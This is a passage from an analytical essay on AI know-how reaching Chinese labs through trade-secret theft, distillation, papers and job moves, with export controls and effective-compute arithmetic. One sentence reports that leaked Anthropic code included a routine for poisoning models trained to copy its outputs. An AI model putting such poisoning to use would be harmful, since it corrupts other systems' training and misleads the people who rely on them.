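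The theft convictions stand, though Ding is appealing. Even these are narrower than the page count suggests. The jury found that prosecutors had failed to prove 97 of 112 alleged trade secrets, according to a defence motion quoted in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026). In September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reported.

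Ding apparently turned none of this into a product. His lawyers cited the judge's finding that he had never used the documents to build one and seemed incapable of getting his start-up going, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Hytera already made and sold radios when it got Motorola's code, whereas Ding had files, his own experience and a pitch to investors. The TPU files would have been especially hard to use, because a start-up in China would have had to design similar chips and then find a factory to make them.

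A large Chinese company that already ran its own data centres might have got much more from the same pages. An organised thief might also have avoided getting caught, so a failure as complete as Ding's may be more common among thefts that reach court than among those that don't.

In October the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (a Chinese start-up investor) and three affiliated partnerships. It accused them of taking part in or supporting the theft, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The sanctions are a government decision, not a court finding, and they don't establish that MiraclePlus received any of Google's files.

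### Learning from a rival's answers

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a great many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The developer doesn't need to break into a system or get help from a disloyal employee. If the answers include worked steps, the weaker model can also learn how to approach the problems. Labs routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The current dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

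In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. OpenAI made similar accusations early in the year. In April White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told federal agencies that actors based mostly in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*.

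Three US security agencies followed in September with an advisory that named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. They said the activity had been going on since at least late 2024 and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Later that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

Most of the public replies have come from Beijing. The four companies in the advisory did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), and the foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded. Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use,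 and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. In July, Beijing had already accused American firms of training on Chinese models, according to AFP's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

The two governments are partly arguing about different things, because distillation can be a normal technique and still break a supplier's terms of use if the developer gets access through false accounts. Lohn was unsure whether it also breaks American laws on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage. This legal uncertainty makes distillation harder to classify than Ding's theft.

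The American labs compete with the companies they accuse, but they can also see account and traffic records that outsiders cannot, and Anthropic's figures are specific enough to take seriously. The claim that a particular Chinese model owes its quality to distillation is weaker. When American officials made that claim in July about Moonshot's Kimi K3, researchers replied that the evidence was lacking, and some pointed to the model's own technical innovations (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

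If each of the 16 million exchanges contained roughly 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), they would total about 16 billion. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, over 900 times as many. Outputs on the scale Anthropic reported therefore could not replace a model's basic training, but they could matter a great deal in later stages. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that training on about 800,000 examples, mostly generated with its R1 reasoning model, had made several smaller open models much better at mathematics and programming. Anthropic's figure is 20 times as large, but it covers three labs, and nobody outside those labs knows how many of the answers they used.

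DeepSeek's smaller models improved but generally remained weaker than R1. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has concluded from this kind of limit that Chinese developers "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". That might be true of a lab that did nothing else, but one that adds its own data, training methods and experiments could in principle pass the model it learned from. Anthropic itself warned in September that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos in hacking ability, according to Ruberry. Z.ai would have had difficulty getting outputs from Mythos at least until April, when Lohn described it as unavailable, though Z.ai could have learned from other models.

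Distillation also leaves the recipient dependent on a hostile supplier. The American lab can close accounts, hide its model's reasoning steps or tamper with the answers. According to Lohn, source code that leaked from Anthropic in the spring included a routine for poisoning models trained to copy its product. Even without such countermeasures, a developer can learn from the outputs how the stronger model behaves but not how its makers produced that behavior.

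### Papers, open models and job moves

Chinese developers can learn a great deal without breaking any rules. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, and researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential paper on learning from human preferences. As with mobile standards, anyone could read the method and much of the reasoning behind it. The leading American labs now disclose far less about how they train their best models, so their papers are a better guide to older techniques than to those of 2026.

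Anyone can download and modify a model released with open weights. Meta's releases gave Chinese engineers strong models to study and adapt. Lohn judges that Chinese companies have since taken the lead among open models. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on these Chinese models. Chinese labs also learn from one another's releases. When DeepSeek publishes a model with a detailed paper, Moonshot and Alibaba can examine both.

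This public work is the best evidence of conversion in AI. DeepSeek's papers describe changes to the transformer that reduce the memory and computation it needs, and other developers have adopted some of these changes. A company that had only copied a foreign method would have struggled to improve it, explain the improvement and release a working model for others to test. This doesn't rule out distillation or secret help, but it means Chinese labs have the expertise to use outside knowledge.

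Researchers who change jobs can bring know-how that papers omit. In 2025 Wu Yonghui, a senior Google researcher, joined ByteDance to lead fundamental AI research, and Yao Shunyu, who had worked at OpenAI, became chief AI scientist at Tencent. Such moves are lawful if the researchers don't take their former employers' secrets with them. Liang Mong-Song brought SMIC years of experience in developing chip processes, and an AI researcher can likewise bring a sense of which experiments are worth running. Nobody has measured how much difference these hires made to a Chinese model, and both companies already had large research teams when they hired them.

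Lohn argues that China has used both rewards and pressure to bring researchers home, and that American policies made this easier by driving foreign talent away. Know-how that once came only with the people who held it may also be getting easier to steal as files. As companies reorganise their work around AI systems, they write down more of what experienced staff used to keep in their heads. A hacker who could once have taken only a blueprint might then also get the record of what went wrong when engineers tried to build from it.

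### Why so little is public

None of these cases shows a Chinese lab training a model with an algorithmic insight stolen from an American lab. The leak of Anthropic's source code perhaps comes closest, because software built around a model can contain algorithmic insights as RAND defines them. But anyone could read the code once it leaked, and it is unclear whether any Chinese developer gained much from it.

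How much this silence means depends on how likely a theft would have been to come to light. Suppose that p is the chance, before looking at the evidence, that a theft took place, and d is the chance that the public would have learned of it. If no evidence appears, the remaining chance of theft is

p × (1 − d) ÷ (p × (1 − d) + 1 − p)

If a theft initially seems as likely as not and none has come to light, an 80% chance that it would have been exposed lowers the estimated probability of theft from 50% to about 17%. A 10% chance of exposure lowers it only to about 47%.

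A small insight probably belongs near the lower figure. Motorola could show that Hytera's software contained Motorola's own programming mistakes, but a training technique described over dinner might leave no trace in the finished model. Labs also often discover the same methods independently, so a shared method proves little. The experts RAND consulted thought that even weak adversaries could readily exploit human sources, but that is a judgement about what is possible and doesn't show that Chinese labs have done it.

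The silence is better evidence against a large Chinese lab having copied an American competitor's entire training system. Dozens of engineers would have had to work with the code, and some of them would later have changed jobs. American labs have also been quick to accuse Chinese rivals of distillation. They would have had reason to complain if they had recognised one of their own unpublished techniques in a Chinese paper, although they might have kept quiet to avoid confirming that it worked.

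The public evidence therefore doesn't show whether Chinese AI rests on stolen insights, or whether any important insight has leaked at all. A comparison of code, like the one that exposed Hytera, could settle a particular case, but an American lab would first have to get a court to make its Chinese rival hand over its training code.

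## When acquired AI know-how would produce parity

Nobody outside the labs knows which American training methods have leaked, but we can estimate what a leak would be worth. A method costs almost nothing to copy, and Chinese labs have engineers who could use it. Its value to a Chinese lab would depend mostly on how many chips the lab had and how soon the leading American lab found a better method.

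### How AI compares with the industrial cases

The table scores Chinese AI on the same six conditions as the industrial cases, again from 0 (unfavourable) to 2 (favourable).

| Condition | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Control of home market | 2 | Both American companies and Beijing keep American AI services out of China |
| Foreign tools and parts | 1 | Labs can get some advanced American chips, but the rules are tightening |
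| Prior engineering base | 2 | Several labs already train strong models and publish improvements |
| Slow frontier | 0 | Better models appear every few months |
| Few interdependent suppliers | 1 | A lab needs few difficult inputs, but its chips have a long supply chain |
| Quick feedback | 2 | Engineers can test many ideas on small models in hours or days |

AI scores 8 out of 12, the same as etching, one point below switches and mobile networks, and twice as high as memory chips. It resembles telecoms in its engineers, its quick experiments and its reliance on software, which a thief can copy exactly, as Hytera did. It resembles chipmaking because its frontier moves fast and it depends on products that a foreign government restricts.

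The total score understates the importance of chips. If the United States cut off all supplies of American chips, the score would fall by only one point, but Chinese labs would be badly hurt, as Fujian Jinhua was when its American toolmakers left.

The score for feedback may also be too high, because a full training run takes months and some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones.

### Models, compute and the November rule

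The gap between Chinese models and the leading American ones is small. Lohn said in April 2026 that it had tended to be about half a year. It may soon widen, because by late November American restrictions were delaying Chinese releases such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). The gap in compute is probably larger, but it is harder to measure because labs rarely disclose how many chips they use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite public reports that DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models with about a tenth of the compute and budget of leading American ones. But DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million covered only V3's final training run, and analysts have put the company's total spending on servers at around $1.6 billion.

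In January 2026 the Commerce Department began judging applications to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Exports of each kind of chip could provide at most half the processing power that the same kind supplied to American customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Yet in April the commerce secretary told the Senate that China had not bought any of these chips. Lohn, who cites this testimony, thinks Beijing prefers to build up its own chipmakers even if that means shortages for now. So part of the shortage was Beijing's choice, although Chinese companies were also smuggling in billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips.

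Chinese labs could also rent chips in other countries, but a rule that took effect on 19 November restricts this. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the limits on shipping chips. The rule applies worldwide and requires a seller to get a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

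The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of a chip's computing power. The H200 is rated at about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H200s, counted across all linked data centres. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 chips with a similar rating to train V3. The rule also requires licences for most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS fears buyers will pass them on.

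The full effect will come later, because data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Moonshot usually goes six months between major releases and expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). On average, its newest model would then be at least six months old instead of three.

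The same rule formally abolishes the export-control category for model weights, which the government created in January 2025 and stopped enforcing four months later. Washington therefore relies more on chip controls, while the protection of weights depends largely on the labs' own security and ordinary laws against theft.

### What a complete theft would be worth

Effective compute is a lab's physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, so a method that gets the same result from half the physical compute doubles the lab's effective compute. The measure can be used to compare a lab with better methods to one with more chips.

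With the compute needed for a fixed result halving every eight months, the rate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report, efficiency grows each year by a factor of

2^(12/8) = 2.83

Suppose that a Chinese lab has a tenth of the leader's compute and uses methods that are one year old. Its effective compute, as a share of the leader's, is

0.1 ÷ 2.83 = 3.5%

Now suppose the lab steals all of the leader's methods and uses them perfectly. Its effective compute nearly triples, but is still only 10% of the leader's.

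To close the rest of the gap without more chips, the lab would need methods ten times as efficient as the leader's. At the same rate of progress, that means being ahead by

8 months × log₂(10) = about 27 months

The lab cannot steal such methods from the leader, because the leader doesn't have them either.

A lab with 10% of the leader's effective compute is only about 10 months behind. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that compute for training frontier models grows roughly fivefold a year, and better algorithms bring the growth in the leader's effective compute to about 14-fold a year. At that rate, a lab with 3.5% is about 15 months behind. Moving from 3.5% to 10% through theft therefore saves the lab roughly five months, even though the stolen methods were a full year ahead of its own.

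Real Chinese labs seem to be doing better than this imaginary one. By the same arithmetic, a lab half a year behind has about 27% of the leader's effective compute. The Chinese labs may have used more than a tenth of the leaders' compute for their largest training runs, or found more efficient methods.

Distillation could also explain part of the difference. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that distillation could therefore weaken the effect of the chip controls. But Epoch AI points out that although distillation reduces the compute needed to approach the teacher's level, it does not let a lab surpass that level with the same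 compute.

Parity also depends on how many customers a lab can serve once a model is trained. A lab with a tenth of its rival's chips could serve only about a tenth as many customers with the same model, even if it had stolen the finished weights.

### One theft or a continuing leak

After a theft, the recipient has to keep up with the leader. It might improve more slowly because it has fewer chips for experiments and may not understand why the stolen methods work. Stolen secrets could also displace its own research, as they seem to have done in East Germany.

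The table shows the lab's effective compute as a share of the leader's if the lab's own methods improve twofold a year while the leader's improve 2.83-fold. For comparison, it includes a lab that keeps receiving all the leader's methods after a delay. Every lab in the table has a tenth of the leader's chips throughout.

| | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 3.5% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
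| One complete theft | 10% | 7.1% | 5.0% |
| Continuing leak, six months late | 5.9% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Continuing leak, three months late | 7.7% | 7.7% | 7.7% |

A single theft is worth more at first, but after 18 months a steady leak is worth more, even if the leaked results arrive six months late. An employee who keeps passing on results could be more useful than a hacker who copies everything once. But the leak can end if the leader discovers it or the employee leaves.

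The "no theft" row is probably too pessimistic, because a lab can learn many of the leader's older methods from papers, released models and new staff. In practice, the advantage from one theft would shrink as those methods became public.

Even an immediate and complete leak cannot raise the share above 10%, and that ceiling depends on the supply of chips. If the leader's training compute grew fivefold a year and the Chinese lab's only threefold, the ceiling would fall to 3.6% in two years. The lab would then be almost exactly where it started, despite receiving every secret the day it was discovered.

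### How fast algorithms improve

The eight-month figure, one of several estimates, comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who put progress at about threefold a year. Epoch AI now gives that estimate a plausible range of 1.5-fold to 64-fold. Its own best guess for total progress is much higher, around tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. The older estimate left out training that improves a model after its main run, which has become far more important since reasoning models appeared.

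Other work points to slower progress. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reconstructed the gains of 2012 to 2023 from individual improvements and estimated progress at about 2.1-fold a year. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measured progress of 1.57-fold a year between 2019 and 2025 in an experiment with small models.

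The table repeats the example at each rate.

| Estimate | Gain in efficiency per year | Share before theft | Lead needed to offset a tenfold compute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | 6.4% | 61 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 4.8% | 37 months |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | 2.83× | 3.5% | 27 months |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 1.0% | 12 months |

A complete theft brings the share to 10% in every row. When algorithms improve faster, a year's worth of secrets is more valuable but goes out of date sooner. At 50-fold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, a lab could make up for having a tenth of the chips with methods only seven months ahead of the leader's. It would still have to invent those methods, but a seven-month lead is a much less discouraging target than a 27-month one.

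To find out where the gains came from, Patel and Han also combined model designs from different years with training text from different years. They tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Since 2019, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. A thief who took only the design might therefore miss most of the benefit, but the two kinds of gain were largely independent, so either the design or the data would be useful alone.

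The result may not hold for the largest models. Patel and Han suspect that small models benefit more from carefully filtered text, because they have less capacity to waste. They also think that better designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, an effect their experiment could not measure.

### Gains that depend on scale

The worked example assumes that a stolen method gives a small lab the same proportional gain as the leader. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues cast doubt on this. The researchers removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Most made little difference. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the transformer itself, made training only 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for the whole period.

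Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers of several sizes alongside LSTMs, an older kind of network. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. If the trend continued to the compute budgets of notable models in 2023, switching from an LSTM to an early transformer would have made training about 350 times as efficient. That switch and a better way of dividing compute between model size and training data accounted for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

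The extrapolation is very long, because the largest transformer tested had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Epoch AI finds the general idea persuasive but calls the extrapolation heroic. Even within the measured range, according to Epoch AI, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, from 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 calculations to 26 times at 3 × 10^16. On that slope, the leader's efficiency gain from switching to the transformer would be about 2.6 times that of a lab with a tenth of its compute.

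An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) takes the idea to its extreme with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. Suppose that the leader has 10 of each and a rival has 1 of each. The leader's capability is 100 and the rival's is 1. If the rival steals the leader's algorithms, its A rises to 10, but its T is still 1, so its capability stays at 1. The theft is worth nothing until the rival gets more chips.

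Real methods are unlikely to be that extreme. Another possible reading of the evidence, given in the same appendix, is that labs found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up at the time. Labs with fewer chips have a reason to look for different methods, and DeepSeek's work on reducing memory and computation is the kind of research one would expect from them.

### Secrets when compute is scarce

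Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that stolen insights could help a country offset a hardware disadvantage, and cite DeepSeek as an example of what efficient methods can do. DeepSeek is evidence that good methods help, but not necessarily that stealing them does, since it developed many of its methods itself. A method that simply doubles a lab's effective compute also gives rich and poor labs the same proportional gain.

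A better reason to think that secrets matter more to a lab with few chips is that they can save it experiments. The leader may have used a lot of compute to find out which of a hundred promising ideas still work in a very large model. A lab with a tenth of the chips might never manage to run all those tests, but it could use the results. Gundlach and colleagues make a related point, warning that limits on compute hold back the discovery of new methods as well as their use.

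The best reply is that a small lab may be least able to use the methods it is least able to discover, because an improvement that shows up only in enormous training runs helps only labs that can do such runs. This reply doesn't apply to knowledge of failures, which is useful at any scale, so a list of expensive ideas that didn't work might be among the most valuable documents a Chinese lab could steal.

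American labs could also try to keep more of their progress secret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) presents a model in which developers with small budgets eventually catch up, partly because everyone shares better algorithms. In the model, they would still catch up in the long run if the leaders stopped their own innovations from spreading, as long as some progress remained shared. But it could take much longer, which may not help a lab trying to match this year's best model.

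### Scale and the Soviet bomb

Some people take the opposite view, that secrets matter little if progress comes mainly from using more compute. They sometimes contrast AI with the Soviet atomic bomb. Spies in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, passed about 10,000 pages of technical material to Moscow, and two of them independently supplied the design of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, copied that design. The historian David Holloway estimates that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the spying, so it probably saved them two or three years.

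The design of an atomic bomb is a small amount of secret information that anyone with the right materials and engineers can use. If better AI comes mostly from larger training runs, there may be no equivalent design to steal. AI also advances much faster, so a copy of a four-year-old model would be far behind the best ones, whereas a copy of a 1945 bomb was still a formidable weapon in 1949.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* offers the best statistical support for the importance of scale. In it, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) used benchmark scores and compute estimates for 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 to separate the effects of compute, progress shared by all developers, and each company's own advantage. At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90% of performance. They conclude that no company or country is likely to stay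 dominant without better access to compute than its rivals have.

Company advantages mattered more among smaller models, where some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. Microsoft had the largest advantage. DeepSeek was only 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, so its methods did not stand out on this measure. However, a company's advantage can include gains from distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger "teacher" model, so some of it may not come from the company's own methods.

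The 80 to 90% figure does not limit the value of secrets to the remaining 10 or 20%. The compute behind the best model grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, so almost any other factor would look small by comparison. Two labs with similar compute could still differ a great deal because of their methods. The figures also come from a general-knowledge benchmark and end in March 2025, so they cover little of the later work on reasoning.

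The Soviet case itself offers a stronger reply, because stolen know-how helped the country get around a shortage of high-quality uranium ore. The United States and Britain had tried to corner the world's supply. It would have been slow and expensive for the Soviet Union to separate enough uranium-235 for the simplest kind of bomb from the poor ore it had. But that ore was good enough for making plutonium, and the stolen design showed how to build a plutonium bomb. An AI equivalent might be a way to train a leading model on large numbers of weaker Chinese chips.

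Scaling up also takes know-how. Soviet spies supplied plant designs as well as bomb designs. For a company with plenty of chips, files like those Linwei Ding took from Google could be more useful than a clever training method.

Theft could therefore save a Chinese lab months even if scale matters most, but it would be unlikely to bring lasting parity while the lab had far fewer chips. The shortage could end if, for instance, Washington relaxed its export controls, Beijing let companies buy more American chips, or Chinese factories learned to make enough good chips. Domestic lithography is unlikely to remove the limits on those factories before the early 2030s. If the labs' compute became roughly equal, the same theft that raises the share to 10% in the example would raise it to 100%.

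### AI that does AI research

These estimates mostly describe a period when people did the research. If AI systems take over much of it, better models could speed up the search for still better models. Economists describe how much extra research helps with a number called the returns to research, r:

gain in efficiency from doubling all research done so far = 2^r

If r is above 1 and AI does all the research, progress can keep accelerating without more chips. According to Epoch AI, existing estimates of r are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1. Correcting them for faster recent progress would raise them, but allowing for gains that came from larger training runs would lower them. Epoch AI now thinks such runaway progress is less likely than it previously believed, though still possible.

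Automated research would make old secrets lose value sooner. If it raised the leader's progress from 2.83-fold to tenfold a year while the Chinese lab stayed at 2.83-fold, the lab's share would fall from 10% to 2.8% within a year of one complete theft. A continuing leak that arrived six months late would hold the share at 3.2%, compared with 5.9% if the leader had stayed at 2.83-fold.

Model weights would also be more worth stealing if the model could do research. The thief would gain something like a trained research staff, including some of the tacit skill that SMIC and CXMT had to hire people to get. A single theft could then keep producing new insights, as a continuing leak does.

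But those researchers would need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments. With a tenth of the leader's chips, a lab could run only about a tenth as many copies of the stolen model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that if new algorithms worked best at large scale, even a sudden, large improvement in algorithms might not produce much better models until training compute caught up.

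Data, as well as chips, may limit AI progress. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) looked for ways a shortage of training data could stop AI research from accelerating, and concluded that a shortage would probably only slow it down. If the main shortage turned out to be good data rather than chips, a lab with few chips would be at less of a disadvantage, and stolen data could be worth more than stolen methods. Epoch AI similarly suggests that better practice tasks for models might be enough to drive rapid progress, though it does not know how far that could go.
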